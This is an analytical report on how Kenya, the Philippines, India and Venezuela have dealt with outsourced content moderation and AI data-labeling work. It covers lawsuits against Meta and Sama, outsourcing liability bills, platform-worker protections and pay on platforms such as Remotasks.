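Hosting raters could give a state power over the companies that buy their work, even if the raters' location has little effect on a model's values. Kenya has the fullest public record on this question. Since 2022, its courts have heard claims against Meta, its government has tried to attract more outsourcing, and Meta has ended a contract that supported over 1,000 jobs in Nairobi. Most of this record concerns social media moderation and image data rather than comparisons of chatbot answers.

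### The suits against Sama and Meta

In May 2022 Daniel Motaung, a former Facebook moderator, sued over working conditions at Sama, the outsourcing firm that moderated Facebook posts in Nairobi. Another 43 moderators sued in March 2023, according to *Accordi poco trasparenti tra Nairobi e le big tech* (Otieno, Chukunzira and Saba, 2026), an Italian translation of an investigation by the African newspaper The Continent. Both cases name Meta as well as Sama.

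*Kenya's President Wades Into Meta Lawsuits* (Perrigo, 2024) lists the allegations, which include human trafficking, discrimination, unfair dismissal and intentional harm to the moderators' mental health. Sama recruited young people from across Africa, some of whom thought they were taking call center jobs. The recruits then watched videos of rapes and murders for as little as $1.50 an hour. Meta and Sama deny wrongdoing.

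The moderators' contracts were with Sama, so their case against Meta depends on who controlled the work. They argue that Meta essentially supervised them, set the terms of the job and designed the software they used. Meta replied that it was a foreign company and that its contractor had hired the moderators. In September 2024 Meta lost an appeal on this point. The ruling established that Kenyan courts could hear the claims but did not decide whether they were true, and both cases went back to the Employment and Labour Relations Court for trial.

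Perrigo expected the trials in 2025, but *Ruto's push to protect Big Tech sparks constitutional showdown* (Mutura, 2025) reported that both cases were still in pretrial that September. In November 2026, *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health* (Ngugi, 2026) still described Meta's responsibility for the moderators as an open question.

The claims have since grown. Muthoni, in *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*, reports a demand for 3.6 billion shillings (about $28 million), or roughly $930,000 for each of the 30 moderators. A court could award far less or nothing.

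A related case shows how hosting the work can give a country's courts authority over a foreign company. In December 2022 two Ethiopians, Abrham Meareg and Fisseha Tekle, and the Katiba Institute, a Kenyan legal organization, filed a petition against Meta, alleging that its algorithms amplified hateful posts during the war in Ethiopia's Tigray region. Meareg's father, a chemistry professor, was shot dead outside his home three weeks after the first Facebook post inciting people against him.

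Meta argued that it was not registered in Kenya and that Facebook's terms of service sent such disputes to American courts. *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia* (Gathimba, 2026) reports that the High Court held that it had jurisdiction because Facebook's content review center was operating in Nairobi when the petition was filed. Sama stopped that work three months later, but the case continued, with another hearing set for November 12, 2026.

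Meta therefore could not end the case by moving the work after being sued. A company that left before anyone sued might have a stronger argument that Kenyan courts had no authority over it, so the ruling could give other companies a reason to leave early or never open an office in Kenya.

### Ruto's promise

President William Ruto spoke about the lawsuits at a town hall meeting in Nairobi on December 9, 2024. He said that Sama had faced "real trouble" in court and had planned to move to Uganda "because many of us were giving them trouble". He then told the company's representatives that "we have changed the law, so nobody will take you to court again".

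The law had not changed. Aaron Cheruiyot, the Senate majority leader, had published the Business Laws (Amendment) Bill 2024 only four weeks earlier, and the Senate had not yet debated it. Perrigo also points out that the bill would not protect outsourcing firms such as Sama from lawsuits; any protection would go to their clients.

Part of the confusion may come from a second bill with the same name as Cheruiyot's. EY's *Kenya enacts Business Laws (Amendment) Act, 2024* (2025) describes a law on banking, product standards and special economic zones that Ruto signed two days after the town hall meeting. The two still get mixed up. Kipruto's *How a new bill could deny gig workers employee protections* (2026) describes the pending bill as mainly about banking, microfinance and industrial regulation, which better fits the law Ruto signed.

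### What the bill would change

The workers who later challenged Cheruiyot's bill objected most to clause 10. Mutura reports that they thought it would make the local outsourcing firm solely liable for workers' claims and so shield the foreign client. However, Mzalendo, a Kenyan group that tracks Parliament, published the bill's text on its page *The Business Laws (Amendment) Bill, 2024* (2024). In that text, clause 10 only changes definitions, and the rule on liability is in clause 11.

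Clause 11 would make an outsourcing firm "responsible for any claim" an employee brings in relation to the employment contract. The firm could not defend itself by arguing that someone else had benefited from the employee's work. The clause does not contain the word "solely" or forbid workers to sue the client, so Perrigo goes further than the published wording in describing the bill as explicitly keeping clients out of such lawsuits.

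Clients such as Meta or OpenAI might still benefit, because they could argue that Parliament had chosen the outsourcing firm as the company responsible for outsourced workers. Workers could reply that making one company responsible does not excuse another, and a Kenyan court would have to decide. Clause 10 would not settle the matter, because current law already defines an employer as whoever has entered into a contract to employ someone.

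| Clause | Change | Rater employed by an outsourcing firm | Self-employed rater on a labor platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | New definitions of employee and employer | Counts as an employee in the office or at home | Unclear, because an employer must have a contract to employ the person |
| 11 | New duties for outsourcing firms | The firm must supply tools and answer claims | Probably none, unless a court finds that the platform is an employer |
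| 12 | Safety law covers remote workplaces | Protection extends to work at home | Unclear for the same reason |

The bill might not affect the existing suits. Mercy Mutemi, the lawyer leading them, told Perrigo that the suits rest on human rights protected by Kenya's constitution, so they could proceed whatever happened to employment law. The bill would be more likely to affect future claims that rely only on an employment contract.

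Whether the defendant is Sama or Meta matters most when a claim is large. Suppose a client buys 2,000 hours of work a year from each of 1,000 people, and there is a 10 percent chance each year of a $28 million award. The expected cost is $2.8 million a year, or $1.40 per hour of work. If the outsourcing firm alone had to pay such awards, it would need to charge the client about $1.40 more per hour, so the client would still bear the cost indirectly.

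But if the firm had only $5 million, its expected cost would be 25 cents an hour, and workers who won would not receive $23 million of their award. A rule that limited claims to the local firm would save the client money largely because workers would sometimes not receive all they were awarded.

A commercial lawyer quoted in TechCabal's *Kenya proposes new law to hold outsourcing firms liable for employee claims* warned that the bill's rigid liability rules could deter large outsourcing companies. The bill could therefore reassure these companies' clients but discourage the companies themselves, whose investment Ruto wanted.

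### The argument for outsourcing jobs

The government has a serious case for making Kenya attractive to these companies. Cheruiyot defended the bill as good for the country's growing number of unemployed young people. Ruto wanted Kenya to compete with India and the Philippines, which have much larger outsourcing industries. If a client can easily move work between countries, protections that raise the cost of hiring may lead to the protected workers losing their jobs.

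Kenya's power over a client is limited by the difference in cost between Kenya and the next-best country, plus the cost of moving. In the earlier example, the client buys 2 million hours of work a year, and the expected cost of lawsuits in Kenya is $2.8 million. If Kenya were $1 an hour cheaper than Uganda, the client would save only $2 million a year by staying, so it would do better in Uganda if it faced no similar risk there. If Kenya were $3 an hour cheaper, the client would save $6 million and have good reason to stay.

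The bill could also help workers. Kimani Ichung'wah, the majority leader in the National Assembly, argued that the Employment Act was written for people with appointment letters and a physical workplace. allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026) reports that he said clause 10 would recognize remote workers at outsourcing firms as employees. That could make it easier for a Kenyan who ranks chatbot answers from home for such a firm to claim the protections of employment law.

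The government's case is weakened because much of the evidence for it came from the companies. Sama had an obvious interest in telling the president it might leave, whether or not it would have. Cheruiyot said that "industry players" had asked for the change but did not name them. Meta told Perrigo that it had not advocated for changes to these laws.

Mutemi agrees that Kenya needs more jobs but rejects the idea that they must be exploitative. Her position is easiest to defend when a client has strong reasons to stay, because the client would then pay part of the cost of better conditions out of what it saves by hiring in Kenya. If those savings are small, improving conditions in Kenya alone could send the work elsewhere, as the government fears.

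Ruto also had a political interest in the outcome. Odanga Madung, a technology analyst in Nairobi, told Perrigo that the president had campaigned on economic transformation and that lawsuits against the outsourcing sector were getting in his way.

### From the Senate to the National Assembly

Cheruiyot's bill passed its third and final reading in the Senate on August 7, 2025. Nation's *Kenyan draft law sparks outrage for shielding tech companies from lawsuits* reports that workers' associations protested, accusing the Senate of acting in bad faith to protect foreign companies at Kenyans' expense.

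The petitioners, who included moderators, ride-hailing drivers and people who train algorithms, went to court with the help of the Oversight Lab, a human rights organization that works on technology companies in Africa. They argued that the Senate had broken its constitutional duty to involve the public. Some had submitted written comments, but the petitioners said the Senate's trade committee had not consulted the public adequately or produced a report on public participation. They asked the High Court to stop the National Assembly from considering the bill.

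The court dismissed the petition in June 2026. Justice Bahati Mwamuye concluded that it was "premature, speculative, and legally unsustainable" (Lawi, 2026, *Court declines to halt controversial business laws bill*). Mwamuye reasoned that the bill was not yet law, that the National Assembly could still amend or reject it, and that the petitioners could still present their views there. The court did not decide whether the Senate had consulted the public properly or whether the bill was constitutional, and it left the petitioners free to return to court if a violation occurred.

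In early July the bill was at its second reading in the National Assembly, with debate due to resume on July 28. Otieno and colleagues report that Parliament approved the changes on outsourcing in August 2026. They say the changes make firms such as Sama answer workers' claims while freeing Meta and other clients from legal responsibility. They do not report that Ruto signed the bill, which he would have to do before it became law. Theirs is also the only account here of the August vote, so the bill's passage is less certain than the earlier steps.

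If Ruto signs the bill, the court's main reason for dismissing the petition will no longer apply. The workers could then challenge an actual law, and a judge might have to decide whether clause 11 protects clients.

### Meta ends its contract with Sama

On April 16, 2026, while the bill was pending in the National Assembly, Sama announced that it would lay off 1,108 people in Nairobi. Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026) reports that Meta had formally decided to end a contract that supported a significant part of Sama's operations there. Sama said it had tried and failed to keep the work. Annepeace Alwala, who leads Sama in Kenya, said that changes in clients' programs were standard in the industry.

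The announcement followed Swedish press reports about Sama workers in Nairobi who handled footage from Meta's smart glasses. The reports may have prompted Meta's decision, but cost, quality, automation or the lawsuits could also explain it. Sama no longer did language work, so the contract probably covered images or video.

The footage could also give Kenya authority through data protection law. A data protection regulator can ask what personal images a company collects and who sees them, regardless of who employs the viewers. Such an inquiry could lead to restrictions on using the footage in Nairobi, but it would not give Kenya a say in how a model answers its users. The company could also respond by sending the footage to another country.

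Even at Sama's 2025 minimum salary of $238 a month, the lost jobs paid about $3.2 million a year in total. That is little to Meta but a lot to the people who depended on it, which helps explain why the threat to leave is more useful to the client than to the host state.

It is unclear what happened to the work. If Meta moved it to another country, the episode would show directly how easily a client can replace Kenyan workers. If Meta ended or automated the project, no host state would have gained the jobs, and a more favorable law in Kenya might have made no difference.

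Supporters of the bill can argue that Meta left because the lawsuits had made Kenya unattractive and Parliament had acted too slowly. Opponents can reply that Meta left even though the president had publicly promised protection and the Senate had passed the bill. One departure cannot settle the dispute, especially when Meta's reasons are unknown.

Meta has ended large contracts in richer countries too. In Barcelona, the vendor Telus International cut 2,062 moderation jobs in 2025, citing the end of its contract with Meta. According to The Straits Times' *Meta in Spanish lawsuit over mass content moderator layoffs* (2026), Telus agreed on a layoff package with the main unions. A smaller union, FIST, asked a court in September 2026 to cancel the layoffs, alleging that they were retaliation for legal action that more than half of the workers had begun over pay discrimination based on language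 and origin.

Spain's unions could negotiate the terms on which workers left, but they did not save the jobs. Hosting the work gave neither Kenya nor Spain a reliable way to make Meta keep buying it.

### Courts, government and workers

Kenya's courts and government dealt with Meta separately. The courts could make Meta answer for past conduct, but they had no contracts to offer or withhold. The government wanted future contracts, so it had a reason to limit the lawsuits. Ruto offered to remove the risk of lawsuits in the hope of keeping jobs. A state would have more bargaining power if its government instead used that risk to demand better terms.

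The courts rejected Meta's argument about jurisdiction but refused to stop a bill that the workers opposed. Both rulings were about what a court had the authority to hear. Workers who win on jurisdiction still have to prove their claims and then collect any award.

Workers' associations now take part in politics as well as providing testimony. By 2023, moderators who had worked on TikTok, Facebook and ChatGPT were making joint demands of technology companies (Hellerstein, 2023, *In Nairobi's Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech*). In November 2026, more than 100 former workers were seeking redress for what they called exploitative conditions (Nabiswa, *Outsourcing boom faces scrutiny over cost of digital labour*). James Oyange, a former moderator, told Otieno and colleagues that the government should protect workers but had sided with the technology companies.

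The associations have different priorities. Wycliffe Alutalala, who chairs the Africa Tech Workers Movement and has driven for Uber for 11 years, wants the law to treat people hired online as employees. That could help raters on labor platforms, who usually have no employer. Sama's moderators already had an employer, and their priority is to hold Meta responsible as well. Frida Mwangi, who chairs the Kenya Union of Gig Workers, told Kipruto that the bill was "a good bill" overall but neglected workers at outsourcing firms.

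Workers' associations have limited political influence. They can bring court cases and embarrass a government, but a strike in Nairobi puts little pressure on a client that can buy the same work elsewhere. Some of Sama's moderators also came from other African countries, so they could not vote against the Kenyan politicians who supported the bill.

### Demands about instructions and algorithms

In this record, neither the government nor the workers' associations sought a say in what raters were told to prefer or how a chatbot should behave. The workers asked for compensation, safer conditions, a role in making the law and the ability to sue the client. Ngugi reports that the Oversight Lab's latest demands are compensation for data workers, investigations of the companies and stricter regulation of outsourcing.

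The investment sections of Cheruiyot's bill show the government's priorities. Officials would decide whether a foreign investment benefits Kenya by considering whether it created jobs, taught new skills, raised tax revenue or transferred technology. They could also consider any other benefit to Kenya, which might in principle include influence over how a company trains its models, but the bill does not mention such influence. An approved investor would be entitled to 12 work permits.

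Kenya's other dealings with technology companies follow a similar pattern. Otieno and colleagues found at least 12 meetings, agreements and partnerships since 2023 between the government and companies such as Microsoft, Google and Amazon. In August 2026, for example, the authority building a technology city at Konza signed an agreement with Amazon's cloud division on cloud adoption and training in AI. The known terms of the agreements concern services, infrastructure and skills, though many of the agreements are not public, so the government could have made private requests about models.

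In October 2026 a Kenyan Senate committee rejected the AI Bill 2026 because its penalties and compliance rules might stifle local innovation (Ngugi, 2026, *Senate Committee Rejects AI Bill, Sending It Back to the Drawing Board*). Kenya could regulate AI directly without hosting raters, since a state can regulate products that companies offer to its residents. The size of the Kenyan market would then matter more than the number of Kenyan raters.

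The Ethiopian petition comes closest to a demand about how an AI system behaves, because it concerns the algorithms that decide which Facebook posts people see. The petitioners were people who said the system had endangered them or their families, not the workers who had trained it or the government. They could sue in Kenya because of the review center in Nairobi. That ability to sue may be the most direct link in the Kenyan record between outsourced work and control over a system.

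### From moderation to preference data

An employed rater in Nairobi could argue that a lab supervised the work, as the moderators argue about Meta, and cite the lab's instructions and screening as evidence. More detailed instructions would strengthen that argument while leaving less room for the rater's own values. A lab that reduced Kenyan raters' influence on a chatbot in this way could therefore increase its legal exposure in Kenya.

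Other parts of the moderators' cases would be harder for AI raters to use. The moderators' claims depend heavily on exposure to traumatic material, which a rater comparing advice about a presentation would rarely see. Kenyans who labeled toxic text for OpenAI at Sama would have a case closer to the moderators'. To sue the lab that bought the work, a rater also has to know which lab it was, and many do not.

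Labor platforms would be a further difficulty, because the High Court relied on a review center in Nairobi and the pending bill mainly concerns outsourcing firms and their employees. Labs that wanted to avoid Kenyan courts could buy from platforms instead of firms like Sama.

Kenya's bargaining power would also depend on the language of the work. Moderating African users' posts requires people who know the relevant languages and local politics, whereas a lab can buy rankings of English answers in many countries. Kenya would therefore probably have less power over ordinary English preference data than over moderation for East Africa or preference data in Swahili and other local languages.

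## The Philippines, India and Venezuela: what host governments have tried

Kenya's courts could hear claims against Meta partly because Facebook's content was reviewed in Nairobi. Much of the data work in the Philippines, India and Venezuela runs through labor platforms, which are harder for a government to regulate. Philippine legislators have proposed protections for platform workers, and India has enacted some, though they do not yet cost platforms anything. Platforms came to Venezuela because of its economic collapse, without any visible government policy. Most of the evidence from these countries concerns data labeling rather than ranking chatbot answers.

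### The Philippines: Remotasks and Congress

People in the Philippines were working for Scale AI's platform Remotasks by 2017. *Behind the AI boom, an army of workers in ‘digital sweatshops’* (Tan and Cabato, 2023), a Washington Post investigation, describes its growth. In 2019 the company registered a local firm, Smart Ecosystem Philippines (SEPI), which came to employ several hundred salaried staff and rented space for freelancers. In the southern city of Cagayan de Oro, about 900 people worked in shifts in a narrow five-story building. Their tasks ranged from labeling street scenes for self-driving cars to editing text for language models.

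Of the 36 current and former freelancers interviewed, 34 said Remotasks had delayed, reduced or canceled payments for finished tasks. One received 30 cents for a task that took her four hours and should have earned her $2. Another confronted his supervisor about unpaid work and lost access to his account the next day.

Scale told the newspaper that payment delays were "exceedingly rare". In its statement, *Scale and Remotasks* (2023), the company cited a survey of more than 5,000 workers worldwide, nearly 75 percent of whom rated their experience 4 or 5 out of 5. Both accounts can be accurate, since the reporters and the company probably reached different workers.

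Philippine officials told the Post that the findings alarmed them but they were unsure how to regulate the platform. The department responsible for the technology industry did not know how much such workers earned, and officials also worried about stifling a new industry.

The matter reached Congress within a month. Rappler's *PH labor inspectors so far unable to monitor Filipinos* (2023) reports that Representative Raoul Manuel asked what the labor department was doing about it. David Suarez, presenting the department's budget, replied that inspectors had probably not inspected these employers because they were foreign. Rappler says the workers earned $6 to $10 a day, but the Post gave that range for regional minimum wages, and workers said they often earned far less.

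Suarez's explanation was incomplete, because SEPI was a Philippine company with staff and premises that inspectors could have visited. But they would still have had to show that the freelancers were employees. They were also short of time. In the first seven months of 2023, about 1,210 inspectors checked minimum wage payments at fewer than a quarter of the country's roughly 102,000 small, medium and large businesses.

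Employment status is the main legal obstacle. Platforms usually classify Filipino workers as partners or independent contractors, which excludes them from the Labor Code. Fairwork (2024) suggests that workers may be able to challenge this classification using *Ditiangkin v. Lazada*, in which the court considered workers' economic dependence on a company as well as the traditional tests of employment. A rater who earned nearly everything from Remotasks could argue economic dependence more easily than one who divided her time among several platforms.

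Philippine legislators have kept proposing laws to protect freelancers. The previous Congress considered *An Act Providing Protection and Incentives to Freelance Workers* (2023), and Senator Win Gatchalian introduced *An Act Providing Protection to Freelancers and for Other Purposes* (2025) in the current one. In April 2026, The Manila Times' *House measure seeks freelance workers’ protection* (2026) described another such bill, whose sponsor said that unpaid freelancers "have nowhere to turn".

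The bill most relevant to raters is House Bill 6572, which Representative Chel Diokno and three colleagues filed in late 2025. It covers web-based workers as well as drivers and riders, whatever their contracts call them. It would give them overtime pay, social insurance and the right to bargain collectively, and would require platforms to explain how their algorithms monitor and manage workers. BusinessWorld's *Labor backs bill outlining gig-worker protections* (2025) quotes a union leader as saying that the bill would also let people choose to remain independent contractors.

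Violations could bring prison terms and fines of 100,000 to 500,000 pesos (about $1,700 to $8,600). The fines are small for a company whose local affiliate paid over $2 million in rent in 2021. Prison terms and the personal liability of corporate officers would matter more, but mainly to platforms with officers in the Philippines. A platform could reduce that risk by closing its local office while still offering tasks online.

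Three years after the complaints about Remotasks, none of these bills to protect online freelancers was among the 57 pending measures on the August 2026 list of legislative priorities from LEDAC (2026), the council through which the president and Congress coordinate their agendas. The list does name a National AI Development Plan bill as an upcoming priority. Congress can still pass a bill that isn't on the list.

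### The weight of Philippine outsourcing

The Philippine government has to consider the whole outsourcing industry, which is much larger than data work. An opinion article, *AI legislation taking a wrong turn in the Philippines* (2026), puts the outsourcing workforce at 1.57 million in 2023 and its contribution at 7.4 percent of GDP. Appen's office in Imus, near Manila, had about 1,400 data workers in 2024, less than 0.1 percent of that workforce. A rule that improved data workers' conditions but discouraged call center clients could eliminate far more jobs than data work provides.

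The government has also promoted platform work. Soriano (2021), in *Digital Platform Labor in the Philippines*, writes that officials saw it as a source of jobs and growth, including in the countryside. Along with its protections, Diokno's bill would subsidize equipment to make Filipinos more competitive on web-based platforms.

Existing labor law does affect vendors that hire their workers as employees. Fairwork found that Appen's basic pay in Imus was about 644 pesos a day, 15 percent above the regional minimum of 560. Workers also received the extra month's salary that Philippine law requires each year. But Fairwork could not confirm that they earned a living wage, and 57 percent of its survey respondents worried about living costs always or most of the time.

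Other improvements at Appen came through researchers rather than the state. The company agreed to Fairwork's assessment and made 15 changes, including ending the use of screen-monitoring software, improving appeals and setting up a forum where workers could discuss company policies. Fairwork could not force Appen to take part or make changes, but it obtained more from the company than the labor department is known to have obtained from Remotasks.

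### India: a million jobs and a new social security code

India's government has treated data work mainly as a source of employment. Its policy institute, NITI Aayog, suggested in 2018 that workers displaced by automation could find jobs in annotation. The institute's *Roadmap for Job Creation in the AI Economy* (2025) aims to make India the "AI workforce capital of the world". NITI Aayog wrote it with the consulting firm BCG and Nasscom, the technology industry's trade association.

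Nasscom has projected that India could have up to a million full-time and part-time data annotators by 2030. The news site Context reported this in 2023, along with estimates of 50,000 freelancers and 20,000 full-time workers. Going from 70,000 to a million in seven years would require growth of about 46 percent a year. The Wire's *India's Data Workers* gives the same two estimates for 2024, so they do not show whether that growth had begun. Nasscom is also an association whose members would benefit from policies that encourage such growth, and AI feedback could replace some of the work.

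India's government has little data of its own on data workers. According to The Wire, the country's classification of occupations has no category for AI work, and the closest match is data entry clerk. A ministry can hardly bargain over an industry without knowing how many people work in it or which foreign companies buy their work.

India has gone further than the Philippines in changing the law. On November 21, 2025, it brought into force four labor codes that replaced 29 statutes, according to Fisher Phillips' *India’s New Labor Codes Extend Social Security Coverage to Gig Workers* (2026). One of them, the Code on Social Security, recognizes people who find paid work through online platforms and allows the government to create benefits for them. It also provides for contributions from "aggregators", the companies that run certain kinds of platform.

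How much this helps raters depends on how they are hired. According to Chambers and Partners' *EPF compliance in the gig economy*, the code's retirement savings rules apply to establishments with at least 20 employees. A full-time rater at a large enough Indian outsourcing firm could qualify even if the client is in California. A freelancer who rates for the same client through a platform would not qualify automatically and would depend on any separate benefits the government created.

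A freelance rater seems to fit the code's definition of a platform worker, but whether every platform counts as an aggregator is less clear. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Worker protection regulation in Code on Social Security, 2020*, an aggregator is an intermediary or marketplace that connects buyers of a service with sellers. MTurk, where clients post their own tasks, resembles a marketplace. Remotasks could argue that it doesn't connect buyers with sellers, because it conceals its clients' identities and pays the workers itself. India would also need a way to collect money from a platform with no Indian office.

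The contribution would be modest in any case. The code sets it at 1 to 2 percent of an aggregator's annual turnover, but no more than 5 percent of what the aggregator pays its gig and platform workers. If a platform with a turnover of $500 million paid Indian raters $10 million and had no other workers covered by the code, the cap would reduce its contribution from at least $5 million to $500,000. A rater who earns $2 an hour would cost the platform at most 10 cents an hour more.

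Even this contribution was not yet due when the central government issued detailed rules in May 2026, because it had not set a start date. LiveLaw's *Logged In, Left Out* calls the delay in setting contribution rates "inexcusable" five years after Parliament passed the code. By December 2025, 14 aggregators had joined the government's registration system for platform workers.

Some Indian states have passed their own laws for gig and platform workers, which Common Cause's *Gig and Platform Workers* analyzes alongside the national code. The Wire reports that regulators have focused mainly on work tied to a place, such as driving and delivery, while AI data workers have been largely absent from the debate. A state also has less control over work that can move within India, because a vendor could hire in another state if one made rating more expensive. The founder of Tika Data, an Indian vendor,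 told Context that he had set up in small towns and villages because costs were lower there.

### Indian languages and Indian users

Indian companies selling annotation abroad do not necessarily emphasize languages other than English. Nasscom's *Data Annotation and Labelling Services* (2021) lists India's advantages as low cost, existing infrastructure, startups, and workers with computer and English skills. The Philippines and Kenya can offer most of these too, so these advantages give India little power to raise its price.

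Raters who speak Indian languages are harder to replace. A lab that wants to know whether an answer sounds rude in Marathi needs someone who speaks Marathi, and nearly all Marathi speakers live in India. India's advantage varies by language, since a lab could also hire Bengali speakers in Bangladesh or Tamil speakers in Sri Lanka. It also disappears if the lab will accept translated English data.

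Data work in India can pay more. *Moving toward truly responsible AI development in the global AI market* (Okolo and Tano, 2024) describes Karya, an Indian organization that pays rural workers 20 times the minimum wage for data work and gives them royalties. But Karya set out to raise rural incomes, so its rates don't show what a lab would pay for scarce language skills if it were only seeking the best price.

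India's domestic market strengthens its position. The Wire describes India as the second-largest market for ChatGPT and one of the fastest growing, so OpenAI has a commercial reason to make its answers work well for Indians. That may require Indian raters, even if they cost more than others. The government could also attach conditions to selling AI products in India, and few other host states have as many users.

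Most of the existing work, however, is for foreign clients. Mint's *Meet Indian experts training AI models* (2025) reports that US clients provided 60 percent of the industry's revenue earlier in its growth. The industry could lose much of its income if those clients left, however large the Indian market for chatbots is.

### Venezuela: how a crisis became a labor supply

Venezuela became a center of data work without its government trying to attract the industry. MIT Technology Review's *How the AI Industry Profits from Catastrophe* (2022) traces the change to two events. Around 2017, carmakers began spending heavily on self-driving technology, which required millions of accurately labeled images. At the same time, Venezuela's economy was collapsing, and many educated people with internet access could no longer live on local wages.

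By mid-2018 about 200,000 Venezuelans had registered with the platforms Hive Micro and Spare5, where they made up three-quarters of the workforce. Registrations overstate the number of active workers, but the share shows how dependent a platform could become on one country. The government had helped unintentionally, since some people worked on laptops it had issued to schoolchildren a few years earlier.

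Scale AI followed in 2019 and recruited aggressively. In 2020 it launched Remotasks Plus, a program that promised Venezuelans training, bonuses and a minimum hourly wage. Within months it stopped paying for work beyond 60 hours a week. It cut bonuses at the start of 2021 and closed the program that April, telling workers the program had been an experiment. Scale said its workers in Venezuela earned an average of a little more than 90 cents an hour.

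Earnings can fall as more workers join a platform, even if the pay per task stays the same. If a platform has $100,000 of tasks a week, 2,000 workers earn $50 each on average, while 10,000 earn $10. Having more workers also makes it easier for the platform to cut rates, because someone will usually accept the lower price.

Oskarina Fuentes, a Venezuelan who moved to Colombia, found less work on Appen as more people joined. Tasks had once been available around the clock, and for a time she averaged $70 a week. Later, tasks came irregularly, and in some weeks she made only $6 to $8, less than the minimum she could withdraw. She and other Venezuelans began sharing links to tasks that appeared in only one member's queue, which helped the group's members but did not increase the total amount of work.

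Scale then expanded across Asia, Africa and the Arabic-speaking countries, and Venezuela's share of logins to Remotasks fell, though the fall could partly reflect growth elsewhere. Scale did not leave Venezuela entirely, since one of the women in Mushro's 2025 study was still looking for tasks on Remotasks from Caracas.

MIT Technology Review's account describes no attempt by the Venezuelan government to tax, regulate or negotiate with the platforms. Low public awareness may be one reason. An annotator told Mushro that the work is very little known in Venezuela and that people are always surprised to hear about it.

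### US rules and Venezuelan raters

US sanctions have mainly targeted Venezuela's government, its state companies and listed individuals, so they do not generally forbid American companies from paying ordinary Venezuelans for freelance work. They can still discourage banks and payment services from operating there. Scale had trouble paying its Venezuelan workers and switched from PayPal to AirTM, a digital wallet that handled the local currency better. Currency controls and inflation could have caused this trouble even without sanctions.

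A US Justice Department rule that took effect in April 2025 could restrict the work more directly. It limits how people living in six "countries of concern" (China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela) can access bulk sensitive data about Americans. Health and financial data count as bulk when they cover more than 10,000 Americans. A company may still hire someone in Venezuela to handle such data, but only under specified security measures.

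The effect on raters would depend on what they read. An invented prompt about a presentation contains no sensitive data about a real American, but a large collection of real chatbot conversations might well contain health details. A lab might therefore exclude raters in Venezuela from a project like OpenAI's Project Lily but let them judge invented prompts. A vendor might also find it simpler to stop hiring in Venezuela. The rule generally depends on residence rather than nationality, so Fuentes, who lives in Colombia, would face less difficulty than a rater living in Venezuela.

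The US capture of President Nicolás Maduro in January 2026 could make it easier or harder for platforms to recruit Venezuelan workers. Looser sanctions would make it easier to pay them. But an economic recovery would give them better alternatives to work that paid less than a dollar an hour, and platforms that came for cheap labor would have less reason to stay.

### How easily one host replaces another

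Workers and vendors often describe host countries as interchangeable. Tan and Cabato report that Filipinos' pay on some Remotasks projects fell from $10 per task to less than 1 cent in 2021, around the time the platform expanded to India and Venezuela. The owner of an outsourcing firm that had worked with SEPI blamed Remotasks for auctioning work globally.

The dates complicate this explanation. According to MIT Technology Review, Scale entered Venezuela in 2019, two years before the drop, and was cutting Venezuelan workers' earnings in 2021 too. Competition from India could still have lowered pay in both countries. But Scale may also have been reducing costs everywhere, or the tasks may have become simpler.

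The clearest test came in March 2024, when Remotasks left Kenya. *Popular online gig site Remotasks ceases Kenyan operations* (Wanga, 2024) quotes an email telling Kenyan users that the platform would leave on March 8, without saying why. The technology journalist Jon Gold, summarizing a Rest of World investigation, reports that Remotasks also cut off Nigeria and Pakistan and blocked new sign-ups in India, Thailand, Vietnam and Poland. Workers also reported blocks in Rwanda and South Africa, according to *African AI data workers are being locked out* (Alex, 2024).

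Scale attributed the closures to "enhanced security protocols". In 2025 it told AFP that it had reduced its presence in Kenya and closed accounts for breaking its rules. Both explanations could refer to fraud, but individual violations don't explain why a platform would leave a whole country. The lawsuits in Kenya against Meta and Sama don't fully explain the exit either, because Remotasks left Nigeria and Pakistan at the same time.

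The episode shows that a platform can leave several countries at once with little warning, but not that workers elsewhere took over the same tasks. Scale could have ended the projects, automated them or given them to more specialized raters. It had already begun seeking more contractors in the United States for sensitive work, including work for the Defense Department.

Some of the replacement may also exist only in the records, because raters can disguise their location. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a WhatsApp group that offered verified accounts for Scale's platform Outlier, registered in the United States, Canada and the Philippines. The person running the group had a Kenyan phone number.

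Wages give clients little reason to choose among these countries for office work in English. Appen paid its workers in Imus about $278 a month, Sama's minimum in Nairobi was $238, and Context reported typical salaries of $200 to $300 at Indian annotation firms in 2023. Silva argues that governments face pressure to weaken labor protections because companies can shift work across borders.

Governments may still have more room to raise wages than this competition suggests, because wages can be a small part of what the client pays. OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour, so raising a labeler's hourly pay from $1.50 to $2 would have increased OpenAI's price by only 4 percent, even if Sama had passed on the whole increase.

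The minimum wage may be a government's simplest tool, even for platform workers whom the law does not cover. Appen told SOMO that its new rates guarantee every contributor at least the equivalent of the local minimum wage, and Scale said it had safeguards with the same effect. If these statements are accurate, a country that raises its minimum wage will also raise some raters' pay. But Filipinos working for Scale reported earning less than the minimum in 2025, and a minimum wage as low as Venezuela's once was, about $1 a month, does not protect workers.

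| | Philippines | India | Venezuela |
|---|---|---|---|
| Available workforce figure | At least 10,000 on Remotasks, 2023 (Tan and Cabato) | About 70,000 annotators, 2023 (Context) | About 200,000 registered on two platforms, 2018 (MIT Technology Review) |
| What the government sought | Outsourcing jobs; legislators also proposed rights for platform workers | Data jobs and social security contributions from platforms | No documented demand |
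| What it obtained | Legal minimum pay at Appen; no known concession from Remotasks | A growing industry, but no platform contributions by May 2026 | No documented concession |
| What vendors did | Scale defended its pay; Appen made changes that Fairwork suggested | Remotasks blocked new sign-ups in 2024, before the codes took effect | Scale cut pay and recruited elsewhere |

### Influence over instructions and models

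None of the three governments is known to have asked a lab or vendor for a say in raters' instructions or in how a chatbot behaves. Diokno's bill covers algorithms that manage workers, so a Filipino rater could learn how a platform measured her speed but could not change which answers it told her to prefer. India's policies concern jobs, skills and benefits.

Philippine legislators have taken an interest in how AI systems behave, but on behalf of the people who use them. Manila Bulletin's *Bill of rights law needed as Philippines moves deeper into AI sphere* (2026) describes a House bill that would protect Filipinos from unsafe AI and algorithmic discrimination and give them a right to a remedy. It is one of about 47 AI bills in the current Congress, according to Rappler's *How AI governance is taking shape in the Philippines* (2026).

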